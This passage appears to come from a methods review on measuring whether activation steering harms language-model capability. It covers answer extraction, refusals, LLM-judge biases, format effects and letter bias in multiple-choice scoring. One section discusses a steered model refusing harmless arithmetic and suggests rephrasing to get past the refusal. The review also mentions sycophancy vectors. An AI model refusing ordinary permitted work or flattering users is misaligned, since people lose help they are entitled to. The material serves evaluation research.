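The hedged answer earns full credit because it names a single number. Whether the model should have sounded more confident is a separate question. Giving credit to a response that lists several answers would reward guessing, since a model could list every option in a multiple-choice question and always be right. But in a correction such as "12, no, 13", the model settles on an answer, so the scorer should use the last one.

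Abstentions should be counted separately from wrong answers because they are often better for the user. Suppose a base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 300 wrong, and a more cautious steered model gets 650 right and 150 wrong and abstains on 200. Accuracy has fallen by 5 points, but the number of wrong answers has halved, which the accuracy score alone would not show.

A forced-answer follow-up helps show why an answer is missing. While the intervention is still active, the researcher sends the model its own response and asks for its best answer in a fixed form. Wang, Xue and colleagues used such a prompt for truncated reasoning, asking for one line with an option letter and another with a confidence from 0 to 100. Researchers should give the base and steered models the same follow-up whenever they fail to commit to an answer, and report the original score next to the new one.

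Asking a model again after an unusable reply can change its measured accuracy. In one condition, Wang, Xue and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna roughly the last 1,000 tokens of another model's finished reasoning and asked it to choose an option. The second request raised accuracy from 74.0% to 77.0% in this condition and changed it by at most 0.4 points in the others.

Forced answers include guesses. If the 200 questions in the example have four options each, random guessing would get about 50 right, enough to bring the steered model back to 700 correct answers. The comparison with the base model is still fair if the base model also had to guess when unsure, but those 50 correct answers would not show that the steered model knew anything.

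Forced answers can also understate ability when the reasoning is incomplete. Wang, Xue and colleagues found that accuracy was 71.7% when they stopped the reasoning at 1,500 tokens and forced an answer, compared with 76.9% for full runs. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with no written reasoning but only 17% when its reasoning was cut short. Rerunning truncated responses with a larger token limit is therefore better than forcing an answer.

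### Whether a refusal is lost capability

Suppose steering makes a model refuse harmless arithmetic questions. One view is that this is a capability loss like any other, because the user gets no answer and can't tell a persistent refusal from an inability to solve the problem. Excluding refusals from scoring would also let a model improve its score by refusing hard questions.

The opposing view is that a refusal shows nothing about arithmetic ability, because the model never attempted the problem. A vector that made a model refuse every request would reduce its score to zero, but few people would conclude that the model had become worse at division. The remedy also differs, because the developer needs to change which requests the model refuses, not how it calculates.

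Refusals should count against a model when the aim is to decide whether it is fit for use. But to find out whether it can still solve the problems, researchers have to get past the refusal, for example by rephrasing the question or explaining that it is a school exercise. If the steered model then answers correctly, the loss was recoverable. If it refuses every reasonable version, the loss counts as a capability loss, but researchers should still report that the model refused, since a refusal gives no evidence of faulty reasoning.

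Some refusals don't come from the model. In the experiments by Wang, Xue and colleagues, the hosting company's input filter rejected three requests about one question, and the researchers scored these as wrong. Such errors are not evidence of the model's ability or its willingness to answer.

### How length and hedging affect judges

Open-ended answers have no short answer key to match, so researchers often use a language model, called a judge, to rate them or choose the better of two. Judges may respond to features that have little to do with quality, the best known of which is length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners and losers differed by only about 14 words on average. After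 a program made the writers revise their summaries to a set length, the longer one won 57%.

Longer summaries may contain more useful information, so the 74% may not all be bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, controlled for this by padding answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. The bias score is the share of judgments that favor the longer answer minus the share that favor the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one benchmark, with every score below 0.011, but warns against generalizing from that setting. The same wordy style could therefore raise a steered model's score with one judge and lower it slightly with another.

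Layout had a bigger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Most judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. In a small check with 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Judges also tend to penalize uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found this in every judge it tested, including GPT-4o. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, measured the effect in newer models by having Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one. Six models then reviewed both versions. The confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three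 models tested this way. The rewriting may have weakened a few claims as well as their tone, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this consistent.

These reviewers were judging the quality of research, which leaves more room for impressions than checking a sum. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found severe penalties for informal or non-native writing in essays but only slight ones in mathematics and programming. The mathematics result is weak reassurance because the judges gave nearly all of those answers close to full marks, leaving little room for a penalty.

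To correct for the effects of length and order, Zarei and colleagues equalize length before judging, present each pair in both orders and let the judge declare a tie. Allowing ties and asking the judge to consider each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Soumik combined swapped order, step-by-step reasoning and a scoring rubric, which raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 points. Equalizing length is less suitable for steered models, because forcing them to write shorter answers changes the behavior under test.

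Removing a bias from a reward model, which gives answers numerical scores, does not guarantee that its scores will be accurate. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions. A model based on DeBERTa scored the correct solution higher 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. After a correction for length, the rates were 46.6% and 45.8%. The correction removed the length bias but left the model slightly worse than chance, so its earlier success had come from giving long answers higher scores.

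### Steered short answers scored by a judge

Wu and Henriksson (2026) used GPT-5.2 as a judge in *Persona Matters* to measure how steering affects school work. They steered three models toward and away from seven traits, including humor, optimism and evil, and had them answer ten questions from ASAP-SAS, a set of science and English tasks for grades 8 to 10. Each model wrote 100 answers per condition. GPT-5.2 scored the answers with the official rubrics, which Wu and Henriksson rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

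The shift for each trait is the average score with steering minus the average score without it. When steering toward the traits, the average absolute shift was 0.172 for Qwen3-4B and 0.021 for Qwen3-32B. The largest drop for Qwen3-4B was 0.420, with the humor vector. None of the shifts for Qwen3-32B was statistically significant. Chance variation makes the average absolute shift greater than zero even when steering has no effect. If scores for the same question vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, chance alone would produce an average absolute shift of about 0.023 with 100 answers per condition.

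Some of the smaller model's loss is clearly more than a change in tone. Wu and Henriksson found invented evidence, contradictions and leaked planning notes in the steered answers. For Qwen3-4B, steering away from each trait also lowered the scores, so the vectors seem to have disrupted the model generally as well as changing its style.

It is unclear from Wu and Henriksson's scores how much of the drop reflects lost ability. They did not compare GPT-5.2's scores with human ones, and a judge that marks down jokes in a school answer would give the humorous model low marks even if it had lost no ability. The shifts were much larger in English than in science (0.261 against 0.070 for Qwen3-4B). Steering may harm interpretation more than factual recall, or the judge may penalize style more heavily in essays. Wu and Henriksson argue that wordiness alone doesn't explain the losses, but longer answers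 from gpt-oss-20b did tend to score lower (a correlation of −0.47), so length may account for part of that model's drop.

To measure how much the judge penalizes humor, researchers could rewrite the unsteered answers in a humorous style, check that their content is unchanged, and compare GPT-5.2's scores for the two versions. They could test knowledge more directly by asking the steered model short factual questions about each point in the rubric. If the model leaves out how a substance crosses a cell membrane in a joke-filled answer but can explain it when asked plainly, it still has the knowledge that the rubric was meant to test.

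## How output format can change reasoning itself

A change of format can make a model's answer wrong, as well as cause a parser or judge to misread a correct one. A model that has to answer before showing its working, or fill in a long template while it reasons, may solve fewer problems than when it writes freely. The lost accuracy often returns when the model can write freely again.

### Why the order and amount of writing matter

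Each token a model writes can depend only on the text before it. In the pen problem, a model that has written "150 / 12 = 12.5" can use that result when it writes the answer. If a program instead requires JSON, a data format made of named fields, with the answer field first, the model must write the answer before any calculation, and a later explanation can't change it.

Fan (2026) measured this effect in *Capacity, Not Format* on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH. GPT-4o solved 56.3% of them when asked to think step by step, but 17.0% when told to reply with only a JSON answer field. It solved 58.7% when the JSON had a reasoning field before the answer, so the drop came from the missing working rather than the JSON. The answer-only request lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 5 points and did not clearly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku scored 89.7% on the answer-only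 request, which would be surprising without any written working, so it may have ignored the instruction and reasoned first.

Format can influence an answer even when the request requires no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared answers to requests such as "Name a tree" when models were asked to reply in prose and in a data format. The answers in the data format were more conventional on average, although the difference was statistically clear in only six individual models.

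### Format requests across ten models

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that format restrictions lowered reasoning scores, even though their templates had a field for reasoning as well as one for the answer. One suspected cause was constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the required format. If p is the model's usual probability for the next token x, the constrained probability is

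$$p_{\text{constrained}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is valid}],$$

where the last factor is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for all others. Blocking a likely token can push the model into a continuation it would rarely have chosen.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of constrained decoding from that of format instructions. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on three sets of reasoning tasks: MATH-500, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Each model answered with no format requirement, with a format request in the prompt, and with both the request and constrained decoding.

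Their main significance tests cover the six open-weight models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters. Six models, three tasks, four formats and two decoding methods make 144 comparisons. Accuracy was significantly worse than in free form in 72 of them and significantly better in 4. At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results in each direction, so the 4 improvements could be due to chance. The losses were concentrated in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic puzzles (26 of 48). Only 6 of the 48 science comparisons showed a significant loss, but the science test, GPQA, has 198 questions against 500 in each of the other tests, so a loss of the same size is harder to detect.

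Most of the accuracy loss came from the format request in the prompt. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with a format request, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added. Constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted responses from 55.7% to 92.2% but did not improve accuracy. One exception was GPT-5.4-nano, a closed model, which lost 59 points in mathematics when software enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation.

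Structured responses were usually shorter, by a median of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned wrong most often where the format changed the response's length most, in either direction, with rates over 40% in the extreme groups. Compressed reasoning may cause some of these mistakes, but hard problems also tend to have long free-form solutions, so difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Chance explains another part, because Lee and colleagues drew one random response per question in each condition. About a quarter of the correct free-form answers became wrong under a format, yet average accuracy fell by only 4 to 6 points, so many wrong answers must have become right.

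### How much of the loss was a scoring artifact

Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with extraction rules and a symbolic checker, which missed many correct answers in structured responses, such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the answer key listed only the three numbers. When they instead had GPT-5.4-nano judge whether each response matched the key, the average loss shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 points, so about a third of the measured loss had been a scoring artifact.

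For each format, the paper also counts how often the program and the judge disagreed across all ten models without constrained decoding. Those counts give the loss under each scoring method.

| Format | Loss according to the program | Loss according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 5.9 points | 4.8 points |
| XML | 5.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Markdown | 8.4 points | 1.2 points |
| LaTeX | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |

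Markdown appears to be the most harmful format when the program scores the outputs, but the least harmful when the judge scores them. A researcher who trusted the program's scores would have avoided Markdown by mistake.

The judge may favor some formats, but that can't explain the losses on ZebraLogic, where a program only has to read an option letter. Lee and colleagues tested for such a preference in a separate writing task. Qwen3-32B's texts scored 6.8 points lower when it wrote them in LaTeX, and 7.8 points lower when the judge saw the same texts with the LaTeX commands removed, so the writing itself had become worse.

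### Reasoning first, formatting afterward

If accuracy falls because the model has to answer and format at once, separating the two tasks should help. In the two-pass method, the model first answers a prompt that doesn't mention format, then receives that answer in a second request and puts it into the required structure. This significantly raised accuracy over single-pass formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In mathematics, the six open-weight models averaged 5 to 10 points below their free-form results with one pass, but between 1 point below and 3 points above them with two.

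Reformatting alone can't explain some of the two-pass scores. Olmo3.1-32B scored 8 points above its free-form baseline on the science questions, but copying an answer into a template can't make it more accurate. The second request repeats the question, so the model could reconsider its answer or supply one that was missing. A fairer baseline would also give the model a second chance to answer in the free-form condition. The method also failed in some cases. Nemotron3-nano lost 8 points on the science questions with one pass and 7 with two.

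Hidden reasoning before the visible response had a similar effect. It improved 43 of the 72 comparisons but worsened 11, mostly on logic puzzles.

### A prose control and a longer token limit

A format request is often longer and more demanding than a plain question, so a drop in accuracy may come from the extra demands. Fan therefore compared three prompts. The first asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The second asked for a large JSON structure in which the model had to restate the problem, list pitfalls, check every step and suggest an alternative method. The third, a control, asked for the same content as the second in ordinary prose. The table gives average accuracy over three runs on the 100 hard problems.

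| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's accuracy fell 36.2 points with JSON and 8.0 points in the prose condition. The 28.2-point difference mostly reflects the token limit. At 2,048 tokens, 49% of Haiku's JSON responses were cut off. At 8,192 tokens, only 2% were, and accuracy rose to 84.0%. That is higher than the prose condition scored under the original limit, so writing in JSON can't itself account for the 28.2 points. The prose prompt requested the same information as the JSON prompt but didn't control for the number of tokens needed to write it.

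GPT-4o-mini lost 28.0 points although none of its responses were cut off, and a larger output limit raised its accuracy by only about 2 points. Fan attributes this loss to competition for capacity, because keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field order uses the same generation process as the mathematics. Accuracy fell as the template grew. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0% without JSON, 58.3% with only a reasoning field and an answer field, 47.1% with a medium template and 36.3% with the full one. However, nobody measured the competition directly, and longer templates also demand more content.

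Fan reports no parse failures and concludes that the differences are real reasoning errors. But the scoring rule fell back on the last number in the text, which hides most parse failures. It counted four of Haiku's 49 cut-off responses as correct.

Fan also asked the models to solve each problem in plain language and then convert the solution to JSON at the end of the same response. This delayed formatting recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o scored higher than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning (58.3% against 53.0%), though the gain was not significant. The delayed version also used a much smaller template, with three main fields. Since a small template lowered these models' scores little or not at all even without a delay, the recovery can't be attributed to the delay alone. Either way, the models could still solve most of the problems they had missed.

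### Strong models and null results

Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it and found little or no loss in three recent closed models. Fan argues that the tasks were too easy to reveal a loss in these models. On 133 AIME problems, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% in free form to 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Its 4.0-point drop on GPQA was not significant either. Pooling the two tests gives a significant result, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory, and adding a third, much harder test removes the significance. Opus 4.7 may lose a little accuracy with JSON, but these results are too weak to establish that.

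The results for Haiku 4.5, which appears in both papers, help explain the disagreement. In *The Format Tax*, requesting JSON raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 1.1 points, with an 8,192-token limit and a two-field template. Fan's 36-point loss shrank to 4.7 points at the same token limit, and Fan's harder problems or larger template could account for the remaining loss.

The evidence that Sonnet is immune is also weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated a test with the full JSON template, Sonnet's accuracy was 60% and then 63%, down from 93%, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. If that is right, an unannounced update lowered accuracy by about 30 points, and only in the condition with the long template.

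*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports no causal effect of format on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 cases. The cases are 24 combinations of task and format, each counted at two significance levels. Format had a significant effect in two combinations at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, when chance would produce about one and two. One of the effects was an improvement. The template placed the reasoning before the answer, and GPT-4o already solved more than 90% of the problems in three of the eight tasks, so format should do little harm under these conditions.

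The null results have limits too. One task had only 40 questions, so even a rise from 25% to 33% with JSON was not significant. When tracking objects through a series of swaps, GPT-4o lost less than 3 points with JSON, but its successor, GPT-4.1, fell from 98.5% to 85.9%.

For small open-weight models, the size of the loss depended on how researchers handled badly formatted responses. When Yuan and colleagues tested Phi-3.5-mini with JSON, its accuracy fell by 3.0 points if they kept only questions where every response was validly formatted, and by 16.8 points if they kept every question and counted invalid responses as wrong. Neither figure measures how many of the invalid responses contained the right answer.

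### What carries over to steering

In all these experiments, the researchers asked for the format in the prompt, whereas steering changes it as a side effect. The dependence on written working should still carry over, because a model that states its answer first or skips steps has less text to reason from, whether a prompt or a vector caused the change.

A model can also use a layout that harms its reasoning when nobody asked for that layout. Lee and colleagues found that on ZebraLogic, when no format was specified, Nemotron3-nano often started with a Markdown table and filled it in before working through the clues. Early mistakes in the table then led to later ones. Requesting JSON improved accuracy because it made the model reason step by step first. Steering that encourages tables or confident opening statements could plausibly cause the same problem, although this experiment did not involve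 steering.

The sizes of the losses from format requests do not carry over to steering. A format request gives the model a second task alongside the problem, whereas a steering vector adds no instruction and alters the model's computation. Steering could therefore damage the arithmetic directly, even when the response is laid out perfectly. Persona prompts are closer to format requests because they also add written instructions that compete with the question.

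The two-pass method also has to be interpreted differently for a steered model. When a format request is the suspected cause of failure, the first pass removes it. A steering vector has to stay on in both passes, because switching it off for the first would only show that the original model can solve the problem. If the steered model still fails after reasoning at length, the vector may have damaged more than the layout, and recovery tests designed for steered models have to check for this.

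### A steering vector that raises scores

Changes in how a response begins can also make steering look beneficial. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning instead of building them from contrasting prompts. This training strengthened whatever led to answers that an automatic checker marked correct. Without a vector, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with random sampling. A vector at the last layer raised this to 29.4%, and vectors at all layers raised it to 42.9%.

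The last-layer vector worked mainly by changing the first word of the response. No later layer processes the vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely, and its largest effect was to promote "To" as the opening word. Sinii and colleagues tested this effect by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and running the model without the vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. The model therefore already had much of the ability to solve these problems, and a different opening was enough to bring it out.

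The result does not extend to steering in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step" and raised the average only from 11.7% to 14.7%. Vectors at earlier layers worked differently. In Qwen, the second-to-last layer's vector also favored words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon. Steering all layers gained nearly 29 points, and the opening word accounts for at most 11 of them.

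It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning. The training rewarded answers the checker could extract as well as correct ones, and a response that begins with "To" may be more likely to end with a properly boxed result. Prompt format alone made a large difference to another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which without any vector averaged 3.3% when the template asked for answer tags and 11.8% when it asked for a box. Reading the answers the checker rejected, with and without the added "To", would show how many of the extra points came from problems the model had already solved.

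## Multiple-choice letters and likelihood scoring

With multiple-choice questions, researchers can skip answer extraction and read the model's choice from its probabilities. This method, called likelihood scoring, returns a choice for every question, so there are no unparsed answers. But it has its own artifacts, which steering can make worse.

### Scoring letters or whole answers

In letter scoring, the prompt labels the options, usually A to D, and ends with "Answer:". The program picks the letter that the model gives the highest probability as the next token. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question, and the program computes how likely the model is to continue with the full text of each option. The options never appear together in the prompt, so their order can't affect the result. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) also describes a hybrid, which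 lists the options without letters and scores their full texts.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it and short options have an advantage. A common remedy, which *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) uses with the EleutherAI harness, is to average the log-probability over the tokens. For an option made of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, that follow the prompt q, the length-normalized score is

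$$\text{score}=\frac{\log P(w_1\mid q)+\log P(w_2\mid q,w_1)+\dots+\log P(w_n\mid q,w_1,\dots,w_{n-1})}{n} .$$

In an invented example, the pen question has two options of different lengths.

| Option | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy 12 packs" | 3 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| "Buy 13 packs and keep 6 pens spare" | 8 | −4.8 | −0.6 |

The total favors the short, wrong option, and the average favors the long, correct one.

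The choice of scoring rule can reverse a conclusion. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared models before and after quantization to 4 bits. On a test of 2,000 questions, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B after quantization rose by 9.8 points under cloze scoring with averages and by 0.8 with totals. Under letter scoring it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over both orders of the options. The models tested have fewer than 2 billion parameters, and quantization is not a behavioral intervention. Still, a steering study that used only one of these rules would face the same risk.

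### When the model would write something else

Letter scoring assumes that the model is about to write a letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six chat models by comparing the most probable first-token letter with the answer each model wrote out. On MMLU, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, whose accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. For a newer Mistral model of the same size, they differed on 10.2% of questions even though the two accuracies were only 0.4 points apart, so similar accuracy does not show that the two methods gave the same answers.

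The mismatch arose partly because chat models open with words such as "Sure" or refuse to answer. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, which lowered its written score but not its letter score. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust than first-token choices to changes in the prompt.

An intervention that makes a model chattier could widen the mismatch. Suppose the steered model is about to answer the pen question with "What a lovely question! It's B." The next-token probabilities might be 93% for "What", 4% for "A", 2% for "B" and 0.5% each for "C" and "D". The program compares only the four letters, so it records A, although the model would have written B. Some of the 4% for "A" may come from replies that start with the article "A" rather than the answer letter.

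*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) addresses both problems by supplying the first words of the reply, so that the next token has to be the choice. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly scoring can fail without this step. Its prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly and allowed only the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models would have answered the quoted question instead. The scoring program still returned forecasts, but they predicted a reader's success no better than chance. Their average AUC, which measures how well a score ranks cases, was 0.49, and chance is 0.5. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average AUC to 0.62.

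Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the first token of each permitted option. In the pen example, the sum is 7%. A sum below 50% means the model will probably write something else. Researchers can compute the sum for both the base and steered models without an answer key. The scores can still be useful when the sum is low. In another test, "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet comparing their probabilities predicted whether the model's answers to trivia questions were right, with an AUC of 0.86.

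### Preferences for letters and positions

Even when a model is about to answer with a letter, it may favor some letters regardless of which answers they label. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) attributes this mainly to a preference for particular letter tokens and partly to one for certain positions in the list.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured the effect of option order in 41 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They rotated each question's options so that every option appeared once at every letter. One ARC-Easy question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four orders, so it was right only when A was heat. On tests with at least three options, a model's accuracy varied by 16.7 points on average depending on which letter held the correct answer. More accurate models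 changed their answers less often when the order changed, so the problem is probably smaller in the strongest current systems.

An intervention can change these preferences. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization significantly changed how often each of their eight models chose the first option, raising the rate in five and lowering it in three. Steering can also target the position of an answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* builds a vector from the average difference between activations that precede two answer positions, and adding it moves the model from one position toward the other.

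### A steering vector that follows a letter

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector meant to change a judgment instead encoded an answer letter. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations labeled taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. They used the contrastive method of Panickssery and colleagues to build vectors that each pointed from one label to another, such as from taboo to expected. In the prompts used to build the vectors, A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected.

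They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector that encodes the meaning "expected" should favor A, while one that encodes the original letter should still favor C. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of the target relative to the label the vector points away from. The averages cover four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with the effect of random vectors of the same length subtracted.

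| Meaning of A / B / C | Change for the original letters | Change for the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

A change of 4.63 multiplies the odds of the target letter by about 100, which would look very successful under the original mapping. In the second row, the original letter still gains 3.00, a factor of about 20, while the intended meaning loses slightly. The original letter gains more than the intended meaning under every reassignment.

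To separate letters from positions, Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the identifier more than the row in all four models. It carried over to the new identifiers but was much weaker. For example, a push toward C became a smaller push toward Z or 3. In Mistral, the effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3.

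Most of the letter effect came from a small part of the vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions in the activations that most strongly change the letter probabilities and split the vector into a component along them and a remainder. The component had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. The effect also nearly vanished when they built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options, but those vectors barely moved the intended meaning either.

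The pattern weakens or reverses in other settings:

- Across all the NormBank conditions with varied identifiers and row orders, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, unlike the other three models.
- On MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average across models again favored the letter under all five reassignments, but Qwen favored the meaning under all five.
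- On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, the average favored the meaning under all five. Gao and colleagues steered some models at earlier layers in this test and used a different strength, so the task may not be the cause. On NormBank, too, the meaning had the larger effect halfway through the models, and the letter dominated only at later layers.
- For the published hallucination and refusal vectors of Panickssery and colleagues, swapping A and B left 94% to 110% of the original effect.

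The letter effect therefore doesn't occur with all steering vectors, but it is a risk to test for. Gao and colleagues also reduced it by building a vector under each of the six letter assignments and averaging the results. With the averaged vector, Llama and Gemma followed the meaning, and Mistral kept only a small preference for the letter.

Letter scores can also differ from ratings of written answers. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors to Llama 2 7B and 13B and had three language models rate the written responses. The refusal vector strongly raised the probability of the refusing option but did not make the models refuse more in writing. The sycophancy vector made the written answers more sycophantic without raising the letter score. The two tests used different steering strengths, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. But strength alone is unlikely to explain the refusal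 result, because refusal rose only in the test with weaker steering.

### How a push toward a letter changes accuracy

Gao and colleagues measured social judgments, not performance on capability benchmarks, but their result implies that a vector can change multiple-choice accuracy while leaving the model's knowledge intact.

Suppose an unsteered model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, whichever letter is correct. A steering vector then pushes it toward C, so that it gets 96% right when C is correct and 50% right otherwise. If each letter is correct for 250 questions, the steered model gets 240 of the C questions and 375 of the others right, and accuracy falls from 70% to 61.5%. If C is correct for 600 questions, accuracy rises to 77.6%, even though the steered model's capabilities are the same in both cases.

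Some answer keys are very uneven. The hallucination test that Abbas and colleagues used was released with the correct answer always first. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order and 0.5% with the options reversed. Under cloze scoring it got 47.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simple first check is to group questions by their correct letter and report accuracy for each group. If accuracy rises for one letter and falls for the others, this suggests that the intervention pushed the model toward that letter, whereas lost knowledge should lower accuracy for all of them.

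### Permuting the options and changing the identifiers

A stronger check is to ask every question in several orders and average each option's scores. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, use the formula

$$s_i=\frac{1}{|\Pi|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi} z_i^{\pi},$$

where Π is the set of orders and z is the score, before conversion to a probability, of whichever letter stands for option i in order π. If every option appears equally often at every letter, a constant push toward one letter adds the same amount to every average and cancels out of the comparison.

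In an invented example, a steered model's scores for the pen question would be 1.0 for 12 packs, 2.0 for 13, 0.5 for 14 and 0 for 15, but the vector adds 3 to whichever option is at C.

| Options at A, B, C, D | Score for 12 | Score for 13 | Score for 14 | Score for 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 14, 15 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 14 |
| 15, 12, 13, 14 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 13 |
| 14, 15, 12, 13 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 12 |
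| 13, 14, 15, 12 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Average | 1.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 13 |

The model chooses C every time and is right in one of the four orders. A vote would be a four-way tie, but 13 has the highest average. The radiator question is similar. Across the three orders that Phi-3-mini got wrong, heat received a total probability of 1.20, and no other option received more than 0.68.

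Using only the original and reversed orders takes less compute but can leave a bias. Reversal moves the option at B to C, so a push toward C would favor the options that started at B and C but never those that started at A and D. Using all four rotations avoids this.

Averaging doesn't guarantee correct answers. When Ok and colleagues combined each order with its reversal, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. Researchers should therefore report averaged accuracy for both the base and steered models, and how often each model's choice depends on the order. If the steered model's deficit disappears after averaging, it was probably a scoring artifact caused by a letter preference.

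Changing the identifiers to X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 tests whether the drop depends on particular letters, but the new identifiers can cause problems of their own. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that using numbers did not remove the bias and that accuracy dropped significantly. Gao and colleagues first checked whether the unsteered models could tell what each identifier meant, and Llama passed for only two of the six X/Y/Z assignments. A fair comparison uses the same identifiers for the base and steered models.

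Cloze scoring avoids identifiers, but it can't be assumed to be an unbiased check on letter scores. Abbas and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.13) between the changes measured by cloze scoring and those measured by letter scores averaged over all rotations. Some of the disagreement must come from something other than option position.

Average probabilities can also mislead, because they can change when no answer does. Yu and colleagues built a vector to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B and found that it favored the wrong answer on questions where the model already preferred that answer. Suppose a vector raises the probability of the model's preferred option from 60% to 80% on two-option questions. If the model prefers the correct option on 70% of the questions, its average probability for the correct option rises from 54% to 62%, while its accuracy stays at 70%. This would count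 as an improvement on the measure that Panickssery and colleagues used for MMLU.

### What likelihood scoring can miss

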